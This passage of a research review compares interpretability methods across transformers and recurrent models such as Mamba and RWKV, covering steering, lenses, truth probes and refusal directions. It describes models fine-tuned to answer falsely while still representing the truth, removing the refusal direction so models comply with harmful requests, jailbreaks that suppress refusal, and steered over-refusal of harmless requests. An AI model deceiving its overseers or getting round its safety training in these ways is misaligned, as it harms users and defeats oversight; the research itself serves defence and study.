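h₃ = a₃a₂b₁x₁ + a₃b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The readout at the third token is y₃ = c₃h₃, so it is a weighted sum of the three inputs:

y₃ = (c₃a₃a₂b₁)x₁ + (c₃a₃b₂)x₂ + (c₃b₃)x₃

Suppose the state is a single number, the decays a₂ and a₃ are 0.9 and 0.5, the write strengths b are 1, −0.5 and 0.25, and c₃ is 2. The weights on the three tokens are then

2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
2 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.5
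2 × 0.25 = 0.5

If the inputs are 4, 2 and 6, the output is 3.6 − 1 + 3 = 5.6. The recurrence gives the same result. The state goes from 4 to 2.6 to 2.8, and multiplying 2.8 by c₃ gives 5.6. Repeating the calculation for every token produces a table of weights like an attention pattern, with the same caveats as for linear attention.

Mamba has far more of these tables than a transformer does. Ali and colleagues compare a small Mamba-based image model, which has 384 channels per layer, with a transformer that has three attention heads per layer. Each Mamba channel has its own table, which is the sum of one table for every number in the channel's state. Because there were too many to inspect by eye, the researchers averaged the channels in each layer and combined the layers into a single map of which parts of an image influenced the classification. They report that these maps scored about as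 well as maps from transformers on standard tests of such explanations. However, averaging hundreds of channels can hide what any one of them does.

The decays also make implicit attention differ from ordinary attention. The weight from token 1 to token 3 has a₂ as a factor, and a₂ depends on token 2. If a₂ is zero, the weight on token 1 is zero at every later position in that channel, whereas later positions in a transformer can still attend to every earlier token.

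#### Blocking one connection

Attention weights are useful partly because researchers can switch off a single one. In an experiment called attention knock-out, they test whether "played" gets its information directly from "Jordan" by setting the score between the two words to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. Researchers could use the implicit weights to run a version of this experiment on Mamba, by calculating what "Jordan" contributes to the readout at "played" and subtracting it.

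When Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this, Mamba could often still use the word they meant to block. The convolution had already mixed "Jordan" into the inputs at the next few positions, which carried the information forward. Subtracting the leaked part too is difficult because a nonlinear function follows the convolution. The off-by-one pattern probably makes the problem worse. If Mamba writes a word into its state mainly at the following position, the subtraction misses the most important copy.

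They settled for a blunter experiment, replacing a token's input to the convolution with an average value. This stops the token's information from reaching any later position through that layer, so they couldn't isolate its connection to the last word. On 700 facts, blocking the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48, where Mamba passes the fact on to later tokens. Blocking the other words, which specify which fact the prompt asks for, cut that probability by up to half in the early-middle layers. The order of these steps was similar to what Mor Geva and colleagues had found in GPT models by blocking individual connections.

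#### Reading a transformer as a state machine

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested whether a transformer can be described as a machine that moves between a few states. Small transformers learned to predict sequences generated by a process with four hidden states and known transition probabilities. X sorted the transformers' activations into four clusters, counted how often the model moved from one cluster to another, and compared the result with the true probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

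When the visible symbols gave strong clues about the hidden state, training added almost nothing. Trained transformers scored 0.114 (lower is better) and untrained ones with random weights scored 0.120, compared with 0.379 for shuffled cluster labels. The clusters mostly reflected information already present in the input, so the trained models' low score is not clear evidence that they had learned the states. Training did help when the clues were weaker, with trained models scoring 0.221 and untrained ones 0.271.

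Comparisons between architectures need an untrained model as a control. Even an untrained Mamba has implicit attention weights and a convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, so a pattern in either may not be learned. The patching results for induction and factual recall are less open to this objection, because they measure effects on correct answers that an untrained model couldn't give.

### What a fixed-size state cannot do

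On some tasks the two architectures can't use the same method, however they are trained. A recurrent model that has to repeat a text can use only what is in its state when the text ends. If the state has b bits, it can take 2ᵇ different values. There are Dᴸ possible texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D words. When there are more texts than states, some texts lead to the same state, and the model has to give the same answer for all of them. It can therefore copy at most this share of texts correctly:

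2ᵇ / Dᴸ

To copy every text of L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens, a model with a fixed-size state needs at least L × log₂ D bits of state. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a state of 1,000 bits can hold 64 tokens. A model with that state could copy no more than about one in 25,000 random texts of 65 tokens.

Ordinary prose is easier to copy because much of it is predictable. If a model needed only 4 bits per token on average, the same 1,000 bits would hold 250 tokens. Real states are also much larger. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved the limit for all models with a fixed-size state. They point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens. The proof thus rules out perfect copying of very long texts, but a recurrent model might still copy shorter ones.

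Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a transformer with two layers can copy very long texts by a method close to induction. At each step it takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original and outputs the token that followed them. This can fail only if a sequence of n tokens occurs twice. In a random text of L tokens, each drawn from D possible tokens, the probability of a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ, which is under 1% for 300 letters and n = 5. The transformer needs memory for this too, but its memory grows with the text.

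The researchers then trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters until they all copied these perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy fell much more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position.

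The size of the state can't explain why Mamba failed so early. A string of 100 random letters takes about 470 bits, which would fit into 15 32-bit numbers, and a model of this size has a far larger state. Mamba seems to have learned a way of copying that works only for the lengths it was trained on. The transformers seem to have learned the lookup used in the proof, since they failed when the researchers put long repeated sequences into the strings. So the two architectures had learned different algorithms for the same task, even though they gave identical answers on short strings.

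The difference also appears in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia and Mamba a phone book in the prompt and asked for one person's number. Pythia did substantially better at every size they compared, although Mamba is better at predicting ordinary text.

For a recurrent model, the order of the prompt can matter as much as its length. Suppose a prompt contains a phone book and a question about one person's number. If the question comes first, the model can store only that number from the phone book, but if the question comes last, it has to store every entry in case it is needed. A transformer can look back at the entry in either case. Circuits that select what to store should therefore be more important in recurrent models, and researchers who study only transformers have little reason to look for them.

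## Steering and probing recurrent language models

Steering vectors and probes should be easier to move to a new architecture than circuits, because they need only a vector of activations. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues tested three methods developed on transformers on recurrent models. They steered models with contrastive vectors, used the tuned lens to extract a prediction from every layer, and trained probes to find the true answer in models that had learned to give false ones. The methods worked with almost no changes, though some effects were smaller than in transformers. The conference version is *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025).

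These experiments cover transfer from transformers to recurrent language models. They did not include convolutional image networks, so they are not evidence that methods carry over from those networks.

### Contrastive steering

Paulo and colleagues computed steering vectors with the formula given earlier. They took the method and questions from Nina Rimsky and colleagues, who had used them on Llama 2. The questions cover seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting changes from developers), hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

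Paulo and colleagues' fairest comparison was between Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size. Both were pretrained on SlimPajama, a public text collection, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 with Llama-2-7b-chat, but those models differ in training data and fine-tuning as well as architecture.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and about 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Sycophancy responded very weakly in both models, so Mamba's architecture is probably not why. In the larger pair, RWKV responded less than Llama on these two behaviours, but more steadily, since Llama's response didn't always grow with the multiplier.

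The difference between 0.15 and 0.2 is too small to show that Mamba is harder to steer. For each multiplier, the researchers reported the layer with the largest effect, and the largest of many noisy effects is partly due to chance. They didn't report a comparison with random vectors, which would show how much of the effect is chance. They also left the vectors at their original lengths because activations differ in size between models, so a multiplier of 2 isn't the same strength of intervention in Mamba as in BTLM.

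The steering method transfers, since the same formula changes several behaviours in both architectures. As in transformers, steering worked best in the middle layers. The weak result for refusal may be specific to this way of computing the vector, since a refusal direction worked in a later Mamba experiment.

### Steering through the state

Researchers can also intervene on a recurrent model's state, which a transformer doesn't have. Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to it. They expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer, since one edit can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

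They demonstrated this by asking RWKV for a story about dogs. They computed a state vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it once, at the last token before the reply, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token during generation. RWKV wrote the story in French. A vector for hate rather than love produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. These are selected examples, but state steering also worked on the seven behaviours in both Mamba and RWKV.

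Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either one alone, but always less than the sum of the two effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination slightly reduced the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state. For example, if a channel's state follows hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ and steering the residual stream raises x by 1 at every token, then after three tokens the state is higher by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 without being edited directly.

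This overlap can't be the whole explanation. In the example, adding another 2 to the state directly would raise it by 4.71 in total, so the two changes still add together, and the effect must level off somewhere after the state. Converting scores to probabilities explains only a little of this. If each intervention alone raised a probability from 0.50 to 0.65, and their effects on the underlying score added, the two together would raise it to about 0.78, close to the 0.80 given by adding the probability increases. Most of the levelling off probably happens inside the network.

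Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested combined edits on more models. They first measured how a small change in an internal value x affects the final residual stream z, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J = E[∂z/∂x]

Here x can be the residual stream or the state, and z is summed over the current and later positions. Combined with the matrix that turns z into word scores, J gives a direction in x for each word. To replace "Canada", with direction a, by "Brazil", with direction b, the researchers changed x to

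x′ = x + |x·a|(b − a)

If x·a is 3, the edit removes 3 units of the "Canada" direction and adds 3 units of the "Brazil" direction. In one test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country. An edit counted as successful if the new word was among the five most likely next tokens.

| Model | Residual stream only | State only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 93% | 65% | 96% |
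| Mamba-2 2.7B | 87% | 77% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3.5 (hybrid) | 97% | 79% | 100% |

Random edits of the same size succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials, so the method's success depends on the direction of the edits. In Pythia, which has only a residual stream to edit, the method succeeded in 75% of trials.

The absolute value in the formula makes a large difference in Mamba-2. Without it, a negative x·a pushes the activation away from "Brazil". Editing the residual stream without the absolute value succeeded in every trial in Pythia and Mamba-1, but in only 13% of trials in Mamba-2. So a method can work in a transformer and one version of Mamba but need a change for the next version. However, the two formulas can produce edits of different sizes, so the sign may not explain the whole improvement.

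Wang and Reid also ran a harder test than having the model name a word. They edited a concept that the model needed for an intermediate step. For example, if a question asks for the language of an unnamed country, changing the country from Brazil to Mexico should change the answer to Spanish. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the required answer in 16 of 90 trials. Editing the residual stream alone never did, nor did editing both. Across the models, these edits often made the model output the new concept itself, such as "Mexico", instead of the answer. Safety researchers who steer recurrent models should therefore test each location separately, because adding a second edit can undo the effect of the first.

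### Reading a prediction from every layer

The tuned lens shows which word a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream r at that layer:

LogitLens(r) = LayerNorm(r) W

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix that turns it into a score for every word. In the example from the first section, a researcher could apply the lens at "played" after each layer and see where "basketball" becomes the top prediction. But early layers may represent information in different coordinates from the last one. The tuned lens therefore adds a trained correction for each layer l:

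TunedLensₗ(r) = LogitLens(Aₗr + bₗ)

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ until the prediction is close to the one the model makes at its last layer.

The tuned lens needs a residual stream but not attention, so researchers can apply it to Mamba and RWKV. Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for Mamba models of 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4, and compared them with lenses for Pythia, a transformer pretrained on the same text. In all three architectures, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. Both the method and the finding that predictions improve gradually from layer to layer therefore transfer to these recurrent models.

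Mamba's early layers looked different because its embeddings are tied: it uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and to score the next word, while Pythia uses separate matrices. Suppose the vectors for "Jordan" and "played" are (2, 0) and (0, 2). At "Jordan", before any layer has changed the vector, the score for "Jordan" is 2 × 2 = 4 and the score for "played" is 0. The logit lens therefore predicts the word the model has just read, which is rarely the next word, so perplexity is high.

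The tuned lens also had higher perplexity in Mamba than in the other models at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect that tied embeddings are the cause here too, though they didn't train an untied Mamba to check. Tying isn't specific to recurrent models (the original 2017 transformer also used it), so this difference shouldn't count as a failure to transfer between architectures.

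A lens on the residual stream can miss information that a recurrent model keeps in its state. Wang and Reid tested whether lenses could recover concepts needed for an answer but absent from the prompt. One prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", and the hidden concept was Seattle. As Mamba-2 processed "its northern border", Seattle dropped out of the top 100 words in the residual stream at every layer, then returned at the end of the prompt. In the state of block 28, Seattle ranked first from "Needle" onwards.

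Not every concept behaved this way. In a question about which month's birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never reached the top 100 in the state.

Wang and Reid tested each lens on six kinds of task and scored it from 0 to 1 by how high the hidden concept ranked in its predictions. The table gives the lenses' scores on Mamba-2 for three of the six.

| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | State lens |
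|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Arithmetic | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Correcting typos | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The state lens, which uses J for the state, had the highest score on all six. The tuned lens beat the logit lens on five of the six in Pythia but only three in Mamba-2. The tuned lens is thus reliably better at predicting the next word, but its advantage in finding intermediate concepts may not transfer to Mamba-2.

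### Finding the truth in models that answer falsely

The third experiment is the most relevant to alignment. If a model gives a false answer but still represents the true one, a probe might recover it. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose had shown this in transformers by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt.

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b. They fine-tuned a separate version of each model on each of eleven tasks with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and falsely when it contained "Bob". The researchers trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

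The best of their probes uses the difference between two averages, much like a steering vector:

score(r) = r · (mean(r | true) − mean(r | false))

An AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows Bob's false answers. The average over the eleven tasks was 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM. The table gives the results for this probe on six tasks.

| Task | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
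| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Science questions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Multiplication | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Capital cities | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Squaring | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Modular addition | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Mamba's small advantage comes mostly from the science questions, so it isn't good evidence that truth is generally easier to find in recurrent models. Five other kinds of probe averaged between 0.71 and 0.76 in Mamba.

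The probes failed on the same two tasks in both architectures, though perhaps for a different reason on each task. On hard modular addition with "Alice" in the prompt, the models' own answers scored only 0.59, so there may have been little knowledge for the probes to find. On squaring, Mamba's answers scored 0.77 and BTLM's 0.76, but the probes were still close to chance. An average above 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that a probe will work on a new task, even when the model's own answers score well above chance.

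The researchers also built a detector for the change in behaviour itself. For each question, they put the probe scores from all layers into a list x. They calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists for easy "Alice" questions, then measured how unusual a new list was:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single score, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a score of 3.5 has a distance of 3. The detector distinguished hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" questions with an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba, depending on the probe, and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM.

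Both the probing method and the finding transferred. Mamba, like the transformer, often keeps a representation of the true answer when it gives a false one, and a linear probe trained on truthful answers can find it. The researchers trained new probes for each model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. It also tests only a mild form of dishonesty. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights and may leave most of the original model's knowledge in place. A model that learned to deceive during long reinforcement learning might represent the truth differently, whatever its architecture.

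### Amplifying a bottleneck

Mohan and colleagues argued in February 2026 that state-space models need their own steering methods. They tried to improve general performance by amplifying activations at a point where information seemed to pass through too few parts of the network. This differs from contrastive steering, which pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour.

They located this bottleneck in Mamba-130M by splitting each layer's weights into sparsely used parts and measuring how varied their activity was. The measure peaked at layer 20 of 24. In that layer, they set the 668 step-size-sensitive subspaces mentioned earlier to zero, one at a time. They then multiplied by 5 the 435 subspaces whose removal lowered next-word accuracy by more than 2%, multiplied by 2 the 155 whose removal had little effect, and left the rest unchanged. They chose these settings using the Pile and kept them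 the same for every benchmark.

The paper reports an average improvement of 8.27% across six benchmarks. The first version gives this figure for five state-space models, and a later version gives the same figure for seven. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long prompts, steering raised the average score of Mamba-130M from 72.6% to 78.3%. Mamba-2.8B improved less, from 85.1% to 86.8%.

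Some of the other results conflict. The later version reports that steering improved Mamba by 17.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but in its table of controls the steered and unsteered models both score 72.5%. Steering random subspaces reduced accuracy to 67.0%, and steering other layers reduced it to between 59.0% and 69.0%. These controls show that amplifying the chosen subspaces avoids the drop in accuracy seen with the alternatives, but not that it improves accuracy.

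The evidence for the choice of multiplier is also weak. Multiplying by 5 gave the best result of the 17 values tried, raising next-word accuracy on the Pile from 47.0% to 48.5%. But multiplying by 1.5 lowered accuracy to 43.0%, and multiplying by 2 gave 47.4%. Such jumps between neighbouring values suggest that the 1.5-point gain from multiplying by 5 could be noise.

It is also unclear whether layer 20 is a bottleneck. In a separate test, removing its step-size-sensitive subspaces together raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, although removing most of them individually had lowered it. Mohan and colleagues explain that the layer concentrates too much information in a few places, so both amplifying and removing it can help, but this explanation is hard to test because it fits both results.

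The study compares its method only with unsteered models and the same scaling applied elsewhere, so it doesn't show that the method beats contrastive steering or any other established method taken from transformers. The method also can't replace contrastive steering in alignment work as it stands, because multiplying activations by 5 doesn't let researchers choose whether a model becomes more honest or less sycophantic. To compare the two methods' performance, researchers could compute a contrastive vector from correct and incorrect answers, tune its strength on the same data, and run both methods on the same benchmarks.

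## Whether refusal is represented the same way

Paulo and colleagues could barely change refusal in Mamba with contrastive steering, which left open whether recurrent models represent refusal as transformers do. A later study suggests that they at least represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts similarly. A probe that detects harmful prompts in a transformer also works in three architectures with recurrent layers, once researchers rotate it into the new model's coordinates. There is less evidence that these models produce refusals from that difference in the same way transformers do.

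### One direction in transformers

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. All were transformers, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3).

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's instruction, when the model has read the whole request but hasn't begun its answer. For each layer and token position, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They then tested these vectors on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the most effective one.

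Adding the chosen vector to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When they removed the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

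Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear, or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and those for safety were more like one another than like the rest. But steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. A single direction can therefore control refusal in a transformer well, even if it doesn't fully describe how refusal works.

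### Aligning two models with a rotation

In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether the refusal direction transfers between architectures. They took directions from two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and moved them into three chat models of about the same size: Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention; RWKV-6, a later version of RWKV; and Zamba2, a hybrid with attention at only 13 of its 81 layers.

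Without a map between the two models' coordinates, the transferred direction was almost perpendicular to the target model's own refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.01 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

Bosco and Srinivasan ran both models on the same prompts, typically 250 of them, and fitted the kind of rotation described earlier. Finding the best rotation is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Since a rotation T doesn't change lengths, the error to minimise is

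‖H_A T − H_B‖² = ‖H_A‖² + ‖H_B‖² − 2 tr(TᵀH_AᵀH_B)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on T. To make that term as large as possible, researchers split the matrix H_AᵀH_B into three factors, a method called singular value decomposition:

H_AᵀH_B = UΣVᵀ

U and Vᵀ rotate or reflect, while Σ only stretches. The best T leaves out the stretch:

T = UVᵀ

Suppose each model's activations have two entries. For a harmful prompt and a prompt in French, the transformer's activations are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and Mamba's are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). H_AᵀH_B has rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0), which combine a quarter turn with stretches of 4 and 1. Removing the stretches leaves T, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). T maps both of the transformer's activations exactly onto Mamba's, turning (2, 0) into (0, 2) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0).

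A more flexible map could fit even if the two models arranged the prompts differently. Suppose Mamba's activation for the French prompt were (1, 2) instead. The harmful and French prompts would then point in similar directions in Mamba but at right angles in the transformer, so no rotation could match both pairs. A matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 2) would still map both transformer activations exactly onto Mamba's. This perfect fit would not show whether the models share a representation, because a map this flexible could fit almost any pair of targets.

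Bosco and Srinivasan had this problem with a flexible linear map. It sent even some random directions from the source model to directions whose cosine similarity with the target's refusal direction was as high as 0.515. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of most of these models, normally have a similarity close to 0.

A rotation is stricter, but it can still turn any single direction into any other. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their rotation on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. If harmfulness is the largest difference among those prompts in both models, the best-fitting rotation will align the harmfulness directions of the two models even when little else matches.

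The close match between refusal directions also depended on first standardising the activations, which meant rescaling each entry to the same average and spread. When the rotation was fitted to raw activations, the refusal direction carried over from Llama had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and the one from Mistral only 0.35. Standardising raised both to 0.998. Each pair of models therefore matches up to a rotation and a rescaling of every coordinate, a somewhat weaker claim than a match up to a rotation alone.

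### What the controls establish

To test the alignment, Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe for harmful prompts on a transformer, rotated it and applied it to the other model. As a control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, in which the two models' activations came from different prompts. The table gives the AUROC of the rotated probe.

| Target model | Matching prompts | Mismatched prompts |
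|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| RWKV-6 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Zamba2 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The perfect scores partly reflect an easy test, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and a probe could learn differences in wording. To control for this, another test used prompts matched for structure and vocabulary. A classifier using only their surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, but both the native and the transported probe in Falcon-Mamba still reached 1.00.

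For a harder test, they divided the prompts into eight categories, such as figurative language, privacy and discrimination, then fitted the probes and the rotation on seven and tested them on the eighth. In the hardest category, discrimination, the transported probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. Averaged over all eight categories, both scored 0.95. The 0.33 for mismatched pairs comes from the easier test, so it should be compared with 1.00, not 0.75. In the harder test, the probes transported from Llama and from Mistral also beat the mismatched control in every category.

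These results show that a harm probe can be transferred from a transformer to a Mamba model with almost no loss, even for categories not used to fit the map. The two probes' scores also rise and fall together across categories, which Bosco and Srinivasan argue wouldn't happen if the map had only found Falcon-Mamba's own axis. But a probe exactly on that axis would make the same mistakes as the native probe, so its scores would follow the same pattern. The agreement therefore isn't evidence that the two models share anything beyond that axis.

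The mismatched control may also be too easy to beat. If the shuffling paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it removed the information about which side of the axis is harmful. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within the harmful and harmless groups. Another good test would fit the rotation on ordinary text without harmful requests and check whether it still mapped the refusal direction correctly.

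Another measurement by the researchers suggests that the match may not extend much beyond refusal. Prompts that ask a model to play a character add a "persona" direction to its activations. The cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction was 0.65 in Llama's residual stream but −0.30 in the output of Falcon-Mamba's blocks. Since rotations preserve angles, no rotation could map both of Llama's directions exactly onto Falcon-Mamba's. However, standardising can change the angles, and the similarity also depends on where it is measured. It was close to zero in the output of the transformers' attention layers.

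Bosco and Srinivasan also found that removing the transported direction weakened refusal more than removing a random direction. The difference was clear in Falcon-Mamba and in Zamba2's Mamba layers but smaller in RWKV-6. This is the best evidence that the direction affects behaviour in the new architectures and doesn't merely correlate with harmful prompts. The effect in Zamba2's Mamba layers also suggests that the hybrid's few attention layers don't explain its result.

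The study is a recent preprint by two researchers, and other groups have had little time to repeat it. It uses one main model each for RWKV-6 and Zamba2, although a smaller Zamba2 model gave weaker results in the same direction in one experiment.

Shared training data is a larger concern. The chat models come from different makers, which makes the test harder to pass, but the makers may have used some of the same data to train refusal. If Falcon-Mamba learned from refusals like those used for Llama, or from refusals written by another chat model, the shared examples could explain the similarity. Also, none of the transfers Bosco and Srinivasan report is between two transformers, so there is no baseline for how well the method works when the architecture stays the same.

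### Fresh outputs and the accumulated stream

Bosco and Srinivasan claim that where researchers estimate the refusal direction matters more than where they add it. They estimated it either from a block's output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream, or from the accumulated stream, which also contains the outputs of all earlier layers.

They compared the two by trying to strengthen refusal against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Without steering, attack success, the share of harmful prompts for which another model judges the answer unsafe, was about 98% in both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral. The table gives the results for steering vectors of the same length.

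| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh output | fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| fresh output | accumulated stream | 6% | 23% |
| accumulated stream | accumulated stream | 100% | 48% |

The first two rows have to agree for Falcon-Mamba. If r is the residual stream, F the block's output and u the steering vector, then

r + (F + u) = (r + F) + u

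so adding u to the output is the same as adding it to the stream just afterwards. In Mistral the two aren't equivalent, because an MLP follows the attention layer, but the difference between 15% and 23% is within the margin of error.

In the last row, most of Falcon-Mamba's answers had broken down into repetitive text, which the judge counted as unsafe. The 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model gave useful answers to every harmful request. The direction from the accumulated stream failed by disrupting the model.

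One possible reason is that the stream's average difference adds up the differences written by every layer so far. Suppose earlier layers wrote a difference of (3, 0), which reflects the topics of harmful prompts, and the current layer writes (0, 1), which controls refusal. The direction estimated from the current layer's output is (0, 1), while the one estimated from the stream is (3, 1). Steering with (3, 1) changes the topic three times as much as it changes refusal.

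A direction from the accumulated stream can still work. Arditi and colleagues took theirs from that stream in all 13 of their transformers. In one of Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, a small push along such a direction lowered attack success on Llama from 27.5% to 7.5% without damaging the text, but a push twice as large made some answers incoherent. The evidence suggests only that a direction from the fresh output usually works over a wider range of strengths than one from the accumulated stream.

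Another difference is that Arditi and colleagues chose a single token position after the instruction, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan averaged over the tokens of the prompt. That average includes many words that relate more to the prompt's topic than to the coming refusal. A direct comparison would estimate both directions at the same position, and the accumulated stream might do better there.

### Detecting harmful prompts and defending against them

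A transported direction is most useful when researchers have few labelled examples for the new model. Bosco and Srinivasan built two detectors for Falcon-Mamba using the same 4 to 64 labelled prompts. For the first, they estimated a direction from the prompts alone. For the second, they used the prompts to fit a map that transported a direction they had estimated in Llama from plentiful data. They tested both detectors on a category of harm that the prompts didn't cover.

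At every number of labels, the transported direction had a higher average AUROC than the direction estimated from scratch. With 64 labels, the averages were 0.92 and 0.87. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, the transported direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the direction estimated from scratch caught 62.8%.

The advantage disappeared when the labelled prompts covered the same kinds of harm as the test, since both detectors were then nearly perfect. The experiment shows that a transported detector is practical, but it adds little to the argument that the models share a representation because it used the flexible map rather than the rotation. A developer could instead run Llama alongside Falcon-Mamba and use Llama's original probe, but the transported probe avoids the need to run a second model.

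Bosco and Srinivasan then combined a detector with steering. If the detector flagged a prompt as harmful, they pushed the model further along its refusal direction throughout the answer. This reduced the success rate of one common jailbreak in every architecture they tested, from 98% to 5% in Falcon-Mamba and from 31.7% to 5% or less in Zamba2. In RWKV-6, the rate fell only from 47.5% to 27.5%. The RWKV-6 test used 40 prompts, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap.

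The defence worked about as well when the researchers replaced steering with a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector. Both versions stopped every attack in that comparison. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the steered model refused 46.3% and the version with the fixed message refused 47.5%, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model. Steering also stopped working properly when Falcon-Mamba wrote 256 tokens instead of 64, because no strength the researchers tried both blocked the attacks and kept the text coherent. A fixed message avoids this problem. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about the direction than as a new defence.

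A detector for harmful requests also can't cover every risk in a new architecture. Bonetto (2026) argues in *SpectralGuard* that recurrent states bring their own vulnerabilities, because a model can lose stored information without any obvious sign in its output.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in transformers. The harmfulness direction appears at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction at the tokens that follow it.

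In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the refusal and harmfulness directions at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly at right angles in the later layers. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction and left the harmfulness direction active, while others did the reverse. During the first 32 tokens of its answers, the model often represented the text it was writing as harmful, even when it hadn't represented the request that way.

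They used this result to train models so that harmful content activates both directions together. On four kinds of jailbreak, average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless prompts in a standard test. The method worked much less well on requests disguised as computer code, which activated neither direction strongly. In Llama, the success of these attacks fell only from 35% to 29%.

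Chua and colleagues found the same pattern of directions in five model families and suggest that it is a property of aligned language models rather than of a particular architecture. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one developer. But Llama and Qwen, which they study most closely, have nearly the same architecture, so finding the pattern in both doesn't show that it would appear in Mamba. Bosco and Srinivasan tested models that differ much more in architecture.

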